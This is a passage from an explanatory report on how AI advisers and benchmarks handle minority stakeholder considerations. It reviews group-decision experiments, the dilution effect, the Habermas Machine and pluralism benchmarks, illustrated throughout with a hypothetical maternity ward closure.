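A software company can settle some of these disputes by repairing a fault and watching whether users stop getting stuck. The health board has no such test for how much the lack of an interpreter should count, because that depends on what the board owes the women who need one. Counting how many of the five stakeholders accept the item would only show how far they agree. All five could be wrong about its importance, and it could be the best reason to keep the ward open even if only one of them accepted it.

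A longer list does not necessarily lead to a better choice. Bond and colleagues believe that people who overlook half of their objectives probably make worse decisions, but they acknowledge that their studies offer no direct evidence of this.

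## Experiments on groups and readers

Psychologists have tested the harm that critics fear from each rule, in two separate lines of research that did not begin with AI. Critics of listing only shared considerations fear that the list will omit the one fact that should change the decision, and researchers tested this with an invented student election. Other researchers used drug advertisements to test the fear about listing every consideration, which is that weak items will make strong ones seem less serious.

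### Facts that only one person knows

In a *hidden profile*, a group can identify the best option only by pooling facts that its members hold separately. The design goes back to *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), which explains it with an example of three people choosing between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, and all eleven are equally convincing.

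| Facts | Person X | Person Y | Person Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 fact for A | knows it | knows it | knows it |
| 2 more for A | knows them | | |
| 2 more for A | | knows them | |
| 2 more for A | | | knows them |
| 4 facts for B | knows them | knows them | knows them |
| Total for this person | 3 for A, 4 for B | 3 for A, 4 for B | 3 for A, 4 for B |

Each person starts out preferring B, knowing four facts in its favour and three in favour of A. Together they know seven facts favouring A and four favouring B. The facts they all know favour B by four to one, so a briefing containing only those facts would make the worse option look better than it did to anyone beforehand.

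Stasser and Titus wrote profiles of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, B and C had four each, and each of the three had four bad points. Students read the profiles, stated a preference and then met in groups of four to choose a candidate. In some groups, everyone read the full profiles. In the others, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, a different two for each student. In some of these groups, the partial profiles made B look best to everyone, and in the rest they made B look best to two members and C to the other two. All the students knew that the others in their group might have information they lacked.

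| What members read | Preferred A before discussion | Preferred A after discussion | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Partial profiles favouring B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Partial profiles favouring B for two members, C for two | 21% | 17% | 12% |

The members of each partly informed group had all eight of A's good points between them, yet A was slightly less popular after discussion than before. Only seven of these 38 groups chose him, and each of the seven included at least two members who had favoured him from the start.

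The experimenters selected the shared facts to be misleading, so the result shows how badly a group can go wrong, not how often groups do. In many decisions the shared facts support the same choice as the unshared ones, and leaving out the unshared ones does no harm. But nobody can tell which kind of decision they face until someone has collected the unshared facts.

### Why groups repeat what they already share

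One cause is that more people can mention a shared fact. If each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that everyone knows will come up 76% of the time, and a fact that only one person knows will come up 30% of the time. A second cause, according to Stasser and Titus, is that people argue for the option they already prefer and recall the facts that support it. After the discussion, members of the partly informed groups remembered more of the winner's good points than before, although most of them had read those points in advance.

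Discussing facts that everyone in a group already knows seems to do little to improve the group's decision. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on shared information, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed. A health board that already knows about travel time would gain little from an AI that mentions it again.

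A meta-analysis of 25 years of such studies found the same pattern. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) found that groups discussed substantially more common than unique information. Groups were also significantly less likely to reach the right answer when the facts were split up than when everyone had all of them, according to the summary in *Consilience* (2026). Facts can also be lost because people forget them. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, list information overload among the reported causes, because people may have more facts in front of them than they can remember. This is a reason for caution about surfacing every stakeholder's considerations, too.

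### Whether disagreement brings the facts out

In Stasser and Titus's experiment, groups split between B and C chose A even less often than groups that leaned towards B, though the difference was not statistically significant. Stasser and Titus had split these groups because they expected disagreement to help, as philosophers who defend dissent would, since shared preferences might stop people looking further.

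Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, found instead that dissent improved decisions, even when nobody in the group had initially preferred the best option. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, propose a model that helps to explain why results might differ. They argue that the outcome depends on how intensively a group discusses and processes its information, and with how much bias. On this account, two factions would gain nothing from disagreeing if they only restated their preferences.

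Assigning someone to object can also help. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely, but they also had more emotional conflict, which could make their decisions harder to carry out. The benefit may shrink when the shared facts are more strongly misleading, according to the paper.

An AI system could take on the unpopular role of dissenter. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested two versions of such a system in groups of senior and junior members. In the first, the system posted its own counterarguments, and the juniors felt less marginalised, more satisfied and no less safe about speaking up. In the second, juniors could also send the system private messages, which it paraphrased and posted among its own counterarguments to obscure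 who had raised what. The juniors wrote more, but they felt less safe, less influential and less satisfied.

In interviews, juniors said they felt less ownership of points that the system had reworded, and seniors often discounted anything the system had posted. Juniors also felt there was less room for their concerns when the group ignored the counterpoints. These findings suggest that surfacing a concern is not enough. If an AI's briefing mentions the interpreter and the board doesn't discuss it, the minority-language speakers may feel worse treated than if they had never seen the briefing.

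### Groups of language models

Some developers now have several AI models discuss a problem, hoping that the models will pool their information. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks that test whether they do. In one task, four models must choose where to evacuate a town. All four are told that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to the hill, so the hill seems like a poor choice. One is also told that the river is just below the bridge on another route, and a second that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two are given facts about a burning truck in the tunnel on the third route.

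Across 15 models, groups that had to pool their facts were right 30.1% of the time, whereas single models that received all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. On three of the tasks, human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had every fact beforehand. Models that reasoned better alone did not reliably do better in groups. Adding members seemed to make groups less accurate, although each of the larger group sizes was tested on only five tasks.

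Li and colleagues then changed the procedure on 18 of the tasks to find out where the discussions failed:

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| An extra model summarises each round | 24% | 71% |
| Members offer facts and doubts, then vote | 80% | 73% |
| Every member's facts appear at the start | 93% | 98% |

The models could use the facts well once they had them. In ordinary discussion, they agreed on an answer before the decisive facts came out. Telling GPT-4.1 to share everything did not fix this, and raised its accuracy on the three original tasks only from about 23% to 47%. The procedure in the third row is more promising because it doesn't require anyone to know what is missing. Each member gives one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option may be wrong. After two such rounds, each member sums up the strongest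 evidence and the remaining uncertainty, then votes.

These gains may be larger than a developer should expect elsewhere. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those it usually solved with all the facts and usually failed with only some of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 55% after ordinary discussion across all 65 tasks, so its 17% on these 18 tasks is an unusually low starting point. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may share information better.

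Dissent had mixed effects here as well. Adding one adversarial member to a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31% on a small set of tasks where it had done well without one. Sharing every fact first helped both models. For the health board, the equivalent is to collect each stakeholder's considerations separately and circulate the full list before anyone discusses it.

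Hidden-profile tasks have a right answer, but the question of whether to close a maternity ward may not. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) studied questions of this second kind in 1,980 runs, each with five AI models discussing one of 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. Flechtner used the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed to detect meta-consensus. Participants rate a list of considerations, typically 20 to 40, and rank the policy options, both before and after a discussion. A pair of participants scores well if they are about as similar in their ratings as in their rankings. A parent and a finance officer who disagree about equally on both would score well, because their differing concerns account for their differing choices.

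The models' discussions were as respectful and well argued as human ones, but their scores on the index rose only slightly, and mainly on practical questions rather than ethical ones. The models began with about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies, and giving them personas did not make them deliberate as people do. This is another reason not to have models stand in for the board's five stakeholders.

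The index starts from an existing list, so it cannot show that the list omits the interpreter.

### How weak items dilute strong ones

The *dilution effect* is the main experimental evidence against long lists. When people judge something from both strong and weak information, their judgement is often less extreme than if they had seen only the strong information. The usual explanation is that people average the items instead of adding them up.

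Suppose a board member rates the seriousness of the interpreter problem at 9 out of 10, road closures at 8 and parking charges at 2. Including parking strengthens the case for keeping the ward if the member adds the ratings (from 17 to 19), but weakens it if the member averages them (from 8.5 to 6.3).

In *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements*, Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017) looked for this effect in the lists of side effects that US drug advertisements must include. In their first experiment, 804 people listened to a real radio-style advertisement for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half heard all 78 seconds, and the other half heard a version without the three seconds that mention nausea, dry mouth and constipation. Those who heard the full version rated the drug's side effects as less severe overall (5.43 against 5.62 on a seven-point scale).

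Four more experiments, with different drugs and mostly printed material, gave the same result:

| Drug | All side effects listed | Serious ones only |
|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta | 5.43 | 5.62 |
| Lunesta | 4.09 | 4.41 |
| Abilify | 5.33 | 5.74 |
| Concerta | 5.13 | 5.47 |
| Xylopinol (invented) | 5.52 | 5.85 |

Sivanathan and Kakkar pooled these studies with another and estimated the difference at 0.285 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.203 to 0.366), a small but consistent effect. Inattention doesn't seem to explain it, because people who heard the full Cymbalta advertisement remembered more of the serious side effects than those who heard the shorter one.

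The effect on what people would do is less clear. Sivanathan and Kakkar conclude that longer lists make drugs more attractive, but in three of the experiments they report no direct effect on attractiveness. They base their claim on an indirect effect: minor side effects lowered severity ratings, and people who gave lower severity ratings liked the drug more.

There are other reasons not to apply the finding too quickly to advice. People gave one rating to the whole set of side effects, so the experiments don't show that anyone took memory loss or suicidal thoughts less seriously as individual risks. A health board doesn't need to reduce six considerations to a single score. The lists were also short (e.g. growing from four side effects to six in the Xylopinol experiment), so the experiments provide little evidence about an answer with forty considerations.

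Even taken at face value, dilution is a reason to leave out weak items rather than rare ones. Only one stakeholder group named the interpreter, but not being able to talk to her doctor matters far more to a woman than a dry mouth does. Parking charges could dilute the list even if every stakeholder named them. The expected-loss rule should therefore guard against dilution better than counting how many stakeholders named each item.

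### What layout can do

A developer might also keep the weak items but make the strong ones stand out. In the Xylopinol experiment, Sivanathan and Kakkar showed a third group all six side effects, with the four serious ones in larger, bold red type. This group rated the severity at 5.84, almost the same as people who saw only the serious ones (5.85). The formatting apparently kept readers from giving the headache as much weight as the liver damage.

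Neat presentation alone did not have this effect. The Abilify experiment used a Drug Facts Box, a one-page summary of benefits and harms that earlier research had found to improve people's choices of drugs. Dilution still occurred, and the gap was the largest of the five. Order made no detectable difference in a separate study, where ratings averaged 5.62 with the minor side effects first and 5.72 with them last. Those lists were short enough to read to the end. Order may matter much more in a list of forty items if the reader stops after ten.

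Sivanathan and Kakkar did not test grouping items under headings or hiding details until the reader asks for them. The German energy researchers' value tree did both on paper, but they built it to organise an evaluation and did not measure how readers responded. Grouping could plausibly reduce dilution by letting people judge each heading separately. But a busy board member could miss the item about the interpreter if it were listed under "access".

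Choosing what to emphasize is harder outside medicine, because stakeholders would disagree about which concerns to highlight in red, just as they would about loss figures. An AI could instead mark the items that at least one stakeholder calls decisive and name that stakeholder. This would show readers where to look without ranking one group's concern above another's.

### The Habermas Machine

Another way to avoid a long list is to write a short statement that everyone can endorse. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system to write such statements, the *Habermas Machine*, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, on questions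 such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

The procedure takes about 15 minutes per question, usually with groups of five:

1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion, on average about 65 words long.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best drafts.
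4. The participants rank the selected statements themselves, and the winner goes back to the group.
5. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winner.
6. The system drafts and selects revised statements, using the critiques along with the original opinions and the first winner. The participants rank these too.
7. The participants choose between the winning first statement and the winning revision.

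Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by choosing one member of each of 75 groups to mediate. They gave these mediators instructions and promised them a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. The machine's advantage was modest, and the comparison was limited because the human mediators were not professionals and neither side could revise its statement after critiques.

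The critiques improved the statements. In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so in another experiment everyone wrote critiques but only some of the revised statements took them into account. Participants gave higher rankings to the statements that did.

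The groups also became less divided. The gap between the shares of members on each side of a question grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups unanimity rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Participants who only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge. This resembles a comparison between showing people their common ground and showing them every view unedited, and it favours the common ground if the aim is agreement. An adviser to a health board, however, aims to make sure the board knows what is relevant to its decision.

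### How much weight the minority received

Tessler and colleagues measured the influence of minority opinions by converting each text into a list of numbers and placing it on a line between "agree" and "disagree". They then treated the group statement's position *g* as a weighted average of the minority's position *a* and the majority's position *b*:

$$g = w\,a + (1-w)\,b.$$

A weight *w* of 0 would mean that the statement expressed only the majority's view. Minorities made up 29% of participants on average, and their weight in the first statements was also 0.29. It rose to 0.36 after the critiques. Apparently, the first drafts leaned towards the majority, the minority objected, and the revisions moved somewhat towards the minority's view.

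This is good evidence that the machine did not ignore minorities, and it suggests that any AI adviser should show people a draft and ask what it leaves out. But the weight measures which way a statement leans, not which considerations it mentions. A statement about the ward could move a third of the way towards the people who want to keep it open without mentioning that the other hospital lacks an interpreter. Outside raters saw no significant difference between the machine's and the human mediators' statements in whether they included the minority view. Participants' opinions also moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

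### Criticism and later work

Some critics object to making consensus the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never said deliberation should be organised to produce consensus, so a system that optimises for it may work against people's freedom to reason together. Palomo Hernández adds that the choice of what to optimise, the training data and the voting rule all build in a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues reply in part that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement. They also acknowledge that the machine doesn't check facts, so misinformed opinions can produce a misinformed statement.

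Flechtner counts the Habermas Machine among several projects that assume AI models can reliably integrate different perspectives on their own. The experiments with groups of AI models give some reason to doubt this, but they don't test the machine directly, because people write the opinions and critiques it works from. A more direct concern, which also applies to Fish and colleagues' trial, is that participants' approval of a statement doesn't show that it included everything they found decisive.

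A follow-up essay by Tessler and colleagues, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), identifies a weakness in the model that predicts people's rankings. The model may make wrong predictions for people who struggle to express their views or who write most naturally in another language or in non-standard English. In the ward case, those are the minority-language speakers, whose concern is also the easiest to lose. The essay notes that designers could change the voting rule to amplify minority voices, but this would not fully correct wrong predictions.

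Such systems also may not treat minorities as well in larger groups. Tessler and colleagues tested groups of about five and suggest that newer models could handle hundreds of people. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examined ordinary language models' summaries of 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. Every model was worse at representing people who believed that most Americans disagreed with them. The Habermas Machine might do better because it adds a simulated vote and a round of critiques.

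A larger group also means more reading. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator saves the mediator's time but not the participants', who must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would save the midwives an evening, but the critique stage worked because real participants noticed what the draft had missed. Unless someone has told an AI representative that an interpreter is needed, it can't object when the draft leaves one out.

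## Tests of AI systems against lists written by people

Researchers have begun to measure how much chatbots leave out by comparing their answers with lists written by people. Some lists contain views stated by members of the public, and others contain what experts think a good answer should consider. The scores are often low, but they depend heavily on how the testers build the list and mark answers against it.

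### How OvertonBench works

Poole-Dayan and colleagues built OvertonBench to measure how much of the Overton window a chatbot's answer covers, and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They recruited a sample of 1,208 English-speaking people in the United States, representative by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. The benchmark has 60 questions, of which 15 concern political disputes such as gun control and tariffs. The other 45 are about values and everyday life, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. Eight models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, answered every question.

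The procedure has six steps:

1. Each participant gets three questions and writes a short view on each, of 75 to 300 characters.
2. The participant rates how well each of the eight answers represents their perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully").
3. The participant votes "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other people.
4. An algorithm groups participants who voted alike, and each group counts as one viewpoint.
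5. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group's mean rating is at least 4.
6. A model's score on a question is the share of viewpoints its answer covers, and its overall score is the average over the 60 questions.

This applies the coverage formula to viewpoints instead of considerations. Grouping people by their votes avoids some of the trouble with splitting and merging, because nobody has to decide whether two differently worded statements mean the same thing. The groups also seem to be real, since participants agreed on average with 85% of the statements they saw from their own group and 49% of those from other groups.

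But the algorithm could set the minimum group size as low as one person, out of the roughly 60 who answered each question. On universal basic income, DeepSeek V3's answer covered one of six viewpoints, and 1.7% of participants held that viewpoint, or one person in 60. Sorensen and colleagues would count such a view as reasonable only if some evidence supported it. In practice, OvertonBench is closer to a union of all the views in the sample.

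### What the scores show

The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, so a typical answer covered about two viewpoints in five. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculated a score that counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight answers covered it. That score was 0.687, so nearly a third of the viewpoints were still not covered by any answer. A single answer combining all eight might score lower, because people rate an answer as a whole and might dislike the rest of it even if it includes their own view.

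The cut-off of 4 is strict. The formal definition treats a viewpoint as covered if most of its holders feel represented, but the test uses their mean rating instead. If six people in a group of ten rate an answer 5 and the other four rate it 2, the mean is 3.8 and the viewpoint counts as missed. Lowering the cut-off as far as 3.6 did not change the top three models, although it changed the ranking of others.

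Newer models did not clearly do better. Instead of recruiting more people, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict how the original participants would rate answers to the political questions. On these predictions, Grok-4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 scored 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188, the lowest of the 11 models. The predictions are a rough substitute for human ratings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.329 on predicted ratings but 0.226 on human ones. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the systems people use now.

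The test also suggests that answers may seem neutral without being pluralistic. An earlier study, Model Slant, had people compare pairs of answers for political bias. Across the seven models and 15 questions that the two studies share, models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted (the correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41). A bland centrist answer may seem neutral because it offends nobody, even though it represents few people's views.

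With only seven models, though, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about a third of the time. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that developers must trade neutrality against coverage, but it is still a good reason to measure the two separately.

### Counting viewpoints equally or by how many people hold them

OvertonBench reports a second score that weights each viewpoint by the share of participants who hold it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues illustrate the difference with the question of whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. Participants split into six groups by viewpoint. About 61% wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, and about 5% accepted some regulation while affirming gun rights.

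An answer that covers only these two viewpoints scores 2/6, or 0.33, if viewpoints count equally. If they count by prevalence, it scores about 0.66. This is what happened to o4-mini, and the other seven models covered none of the six viewpoints. The scores for other possible answers follow from the same shares:

| Viewpoints the answer covers | Counted equally | Weighted by prevalence |
|---|---|---|
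| Stricter laws only | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Stricter laws and the mixed position | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Everything except stricter laws | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| All six | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Weighting by prevalence means that ignoring a minority lowers the score only slightly. Adding the mixed position to an answer gains only 0.05, and a developer training a model to raise this score would do best to please the largest group first. Across the test, a hypothetical system that covered only the largest viewpoint on each question would have a weighted score of 0.524, higher than seven of the eight real models. In the maternity ward case, minority-language speakers make up 2% of the district, so an answer that lost their support would score 0.02 lower.

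Counting every viewpoint equally protects small groups, but it can also give isolated individuals a lot of influence. On a question about gay conversion, the algorithm found 13 viewpoints. Three models' answers covered only two of them, for a score of 0.15, although 82% of participants held one of those two. The published figures imply that about 61 people answered and that each of the other 11 viewpoints belonged to one person. If only viewpoints held by at least two people counted, the same answers would score 1.00.

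A minimum group size of two therefore turns three of the worst-looking answers in the test into perfect ones. It would also remove the interpreter from the ward list if the sample included only one minority-language speaker. A larger sample would help a tester distinguish a small community from an odd pattern of votes, because it should include more than one person who shares the community's view. Inviting extra members of small groups would also do this, and would cost less.

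The weighting also affected the ranking. DeepSeek R1 ranked second when viewpoints counted equally and seventh when they were weighted by prevalence, though most differences between the models were not statistically significant. The choice of questions made a larger difference. With prevalence weighting, o4-mini was the best model on the political questions and the worst on the others.

Prevalence weighting and the pyramid method both reward an answer for including what many people say. Neither accounts for how much harm an omission would do.

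### Building the list from Reddit

PluralEval, the framework by Mundada and colleagues, builds its lists from about 1,200 Reddit discussions in communities devoted to politics, economics and judging who is at fault in personal disputes. A program splits each comment into single opinions, groups similar opinions and writes a summary of each group. A language model then checks whether a chatbot's answer expresses each summary.

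This is much cheaper than recruiting 1,208 people, and it collects what people say when no researcher is asking. But Reddit posters are not a cross-section of the public. A peer reviewer of the paper pointed out that they are disproportionately male, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to present their results as specific to the platform. A list drawn from an English-language forum would be a particularly bad way to learn what minority-language speakers in the Scottish Highlands need from a hospital. Wu and Bodhwani argue more generally that a benchmark can measure coverage only of the viewpoints its collection process makes observable. They recommend recording who judged each viewpoint reasonable, since that determines whose window the test measures.

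The automatic check also makes mistakes. In a sample of 100 comparisons, it agreed with human raters 80% of the time. Most of its errors gave answers credit for opinions related to the one on the list but subtly different. For instance, it might accept "some patients will find the new hospital harder to use" as covering the need for an interpreter.

Mundada and colleagues argue that the checker's leniency doesn't affect comparisons between models, because it applies to all of them. That is true only if the models are equally vague. A model that wrote in generalities would benefit more than one that named the interpreter.

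The reviewer also objected that PluralEval treats an opinion from a handful of comments much like a far more popular one, which does not fit the political meaning of the Overton window. Mundada and colleagues replied that recent AI research generally counts all reasonable answers equally. They do use Reddit votes in separate tests of whether models can identify popular opinions.

The most useful finding for a health board is that models covered fewer of the opposing views when a user revealed a belief. A board member who writes "We think the ward should close. What should we consider?" may therefore get a narrower list than one who asks without giving an opinion. Another reviewer noted that this experiment counted the viewpoints found across several answers to the same question. A board that asks once would probably see fewer.

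Using a language model to build the list introduces other errors. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark that combines arguments from the debate website Kialo with Reddit discussions, found that models overestimate the number of viewpoints in a text and misread concessions. A parent who writes "I know the ward is expensive, but the road is dangerous" might appear on the list as two people with opposite views. Such errors would lengthen the list of every stakeholder's considerations without adding anything a stakeholder cares about.

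### Whether an answer represents a view or includes it

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* trains small models to give answers with many perspectives by rewarding each answer. An answer can earn up to 1.5 points for covering the perspectives on a reference list, 0.3 for keeping its perspectives distinct and 0.2 for correct formatting. Each perspective in the answer can match only one item on the list, so a model can't get double credit for it.

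The researchers then tested the trained models on OvertonBench's questions but changed the automatic judge's task. The original judge estimates how well the whole answer represents a particular person's view. The new judge checks whether at least one clear perspective in the answer matches that view, and does not penalize the answer for including others.

Suppose a parent who wants to keep the maternity ward open reads an answer that gives equal space to the dangers of the winter road and the risks of a small ward. She might reasonably give it 3 if asked whether it represents her perspective, because half of it supports closing the ward. If asked whether her perspective appears in it, she would give the same answer 4 or 5, and her viewpoint would count as covered instead of missed.

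The new question is better for an adviser that surfaces considerations. The board needs to know that the answer includes the parent's concern, but the parent doesn't have to like the whole answer. The original question may even penalise balance, which could partly explain why seven of the eight models covered no viewpoint on gun control. Someone who deeply distrusts the system might still prefer the original question, because an answer can include a concern in a form that its holders would reject, as when the commission in the Montfort case considered "bilingual services".

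The change also makes the two sets of scores incomparable. With the new question and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, a trained version of Qwen3-8B scored 0.428. DeepSeek V3, the best of the eight models in the original study, scored 0.433 before a statistical adjustment for the questions, but the similarity does not show that the small model is almost as pluralistic. The fair comparison is with models scored by the same judge. The untrained Qwen3-8B scored 0.337 when prompted for several perspectives, and the much larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.441. The paper presents the new question as an adjusted setting, not a replacement for the original benchmark.

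Two details of the training matter for minority concerns. First, the reward for coverage rises in steps and reaches its maximum when an answer covers 80% of the list. If the list has five perspectives, an answer that covers four earns the full coverage reward, so this part of the reward doesn't discourage a model from always dropping the same one. Second, a language model wrote the original versions of what the paper calls "human reference perspectives", and people then reviewed them. The paper acknowledges that the data may favour the values of majority groups.

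### Criteria written by moral philosophers

For MoReBench (Chiu et al., 2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, or about 23 per scenario. One expert wrote the criteria for each scenario, and a second could add to or edit them. Each criterion is weighted by importance, and an automatic judge decides whether an answer meets it.

The second expert can add a criterion the first never thought of, so the finished rubric is closer to a combination of both experts' lists than to only the items they share. A combined list from only two people can still miss considerations, as Keeney's interviews with software executives showed. Neither philosopher is a stakeholder, either. They can imagine what a midwife or a patient would find decisive, but a rubric they both approve may still omit it.

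A checklist of this kind rewards long answers, since every extra paragraph is another chance to meet a criterion. In the training experiments with Overton pluralism, for example, the model's answers kept getting longer when the researchers removed the reward for keeping perspectives distinct, but levelled off in length when the reward was in place.

MoReBench therefore also has a score that corrects for length. The simplest such correction is to divide the number of items an answer covers by its length. The table does this for four invented answers about the maternity ward, using the six-item union as the list.

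| Answer | Items covered | Words | Items per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two shared items, briefly | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| All six items, briefly | 6 | 60 | 10 |
| All six, with a paragraph about the interpreter | 6 | 120 | 5 |
| All six and fourteen irrelevant ones | 6 | 200 | 3 |

Dividing coverage by length lowers the score of the padded answer, which plain coverage would reward. But it also gives the two-item answer the same score as the complete one, and it penalises an answer for explaining why the interpreter matters. Considerations that everyone shares are usually quick to state because the reader already understands them, while an unfamiliar concern may need a paragraph. Dividing by length could therefore push a system towards giving only the shared considerations, even when the rubric includes every stakeholder's.

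A tester could avoid this by comparing answers of similar length, or by setting a word limit high enough to fit the whole list. Reporting validity alongside coverage would also reveal padding without penalising longer explanations.

### Asking models to write the rubric

Models met only about 60–75% of the criteria in MoReBench. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that these scores understate the models' ability, because the philosophers wrote lists of criteria while the models had to write essays. They instead gave the models the philosophers' task, having each model write its own list of criteria for each of 100 cases. MoReBench's automatic judge then checked whether the list included the moral point behind each human criterion.

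| Model | Human criteria met by the model's ordinary answer (%) | Human criteria captured by its rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

(Both columns take the importance weights into account.)

If these figures are right, the models can list many considerations that they leave out of their advice. A health board could therefore ask "What should a good answer to this question cover?" before asking for the answer.

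The small models' results are a reason for caution, however. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a far less capable model, captured more of the human criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Listing moral considerations may be easy enough that even small models can do it. The judge may also be lenient, like PluralEval's, and accept a general line such as "considers the effects on vulnerable people" as a match for something much more specific. The large and small models differ by about 10 points or more on the ordinary answers but hardly at all on the rubrics.

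Zhu and Lazar also attribute some of the low scores to how the philosophers worded their criteria. They found that 44% of the human rubrics broke MoReBench's requirement that criteria be general. Rewriting these rubrics to comply raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. Even when a human criterion and a model's criterion made the same point, a given answer was less likely to meet the human one.

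Whether the rewriting made the test fairer depends on what it removed. Loosening a criterion that can only be met with one philosopher's favourite phrase corrects an error. But if someone rewrote "mentions that the other hospital has no interpreter" as "considers access", scores would rise because answers could pass without mentioning the fact that matters.

### Considerations that only the models listed

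Zhu and Lazar next asked what each side had that the other lacked. They compared the human rubrics with those of 11 models in three stages:

1. For all 500 public cases in MoReBench, they converted each criterion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Criteria on the same side with a similarity above 0.70 became one item. An item was a candidate for being unique if nothing on the other side was more than 0.70 similar to it.
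2. They selected the 100 cases with the highest concentration of candidates found only in the human rubric.
3. For these cases, GPT-5.4 read both full rubrics, without seeing the candidates, and made its own lists of what was unique to each side. An item counted only if both methods put it on the same side.

This left 5,748 items that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in the human one, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. Since the selection favoured the humans, Zhu and Lazar think the ratio would probably be higher across all 500 cases. Requiring two methods to agree also guards against the weaknesses of either, such as a similarity score that drops because the phrasing changed.

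The totals add up 11 separate comparisons for each case, so a consideration that the philosophers missed and every model listed can count 11 times. The average comparison found 5.2 items only in the model's rubric and 2.3 only in the human one. GPT-5.4 was both the judge and one of the models tested, and it had the highest ratio, 4.44. The ratio for the other ten models is 2.11, so GPT-5.4's double role does not explain the overall result.

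A more serious problem is that some of these items may not be considerations. MoReBench's criteria also cover whether an answer reasons clearly and logically. For example, "Explicitly enumerates the stakeholders affected" is sensible advice about how to think through a decision, but it isn't a fact, risk, value or interest that bears on whether to close the ward. The models used the same instructions for writing rubrics, so they may have produced many similar criteria.

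One of Zhu and Lazar's own breakdowns strengthens this doubt. Among the unique items about consequences, harm or benefit, which a health board would look at first, 917 came from the philosophers and 878 from the models. The models' whole surplus is therefore in other categories, though some of it may still be important, such as a duty or a right that the philosophers overlooked. The figure of 2.26 is best read as a ratio of unmatched rubric lines. Counting only the lines that name a fact, risk, value or interest would show how many new considerations the models found.

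### Whether models should contribute to the union

A model is not a stakeholder, because the decision doesn't affect it as it would affect someone who had to drive to Aberdeen in labour. It therefore can't find a consideration decisive in the sense the union target requires. Counting every item from every model would also make the list very long. On Zhu and Lazar's figures, 11 models would add between about 7 and 57 items per case to the human rubric, depending on how much they repeat one another.

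But a model can suggest items for people to accept or reject. Its list could jog people's memories, as the master list did for the students in Bond and colleagues' experiments. For example, if a model suggested "communication with staff during labour", the midwives might accept it at once, and the minority-language speakers could add that the other hospital has no interpreter.

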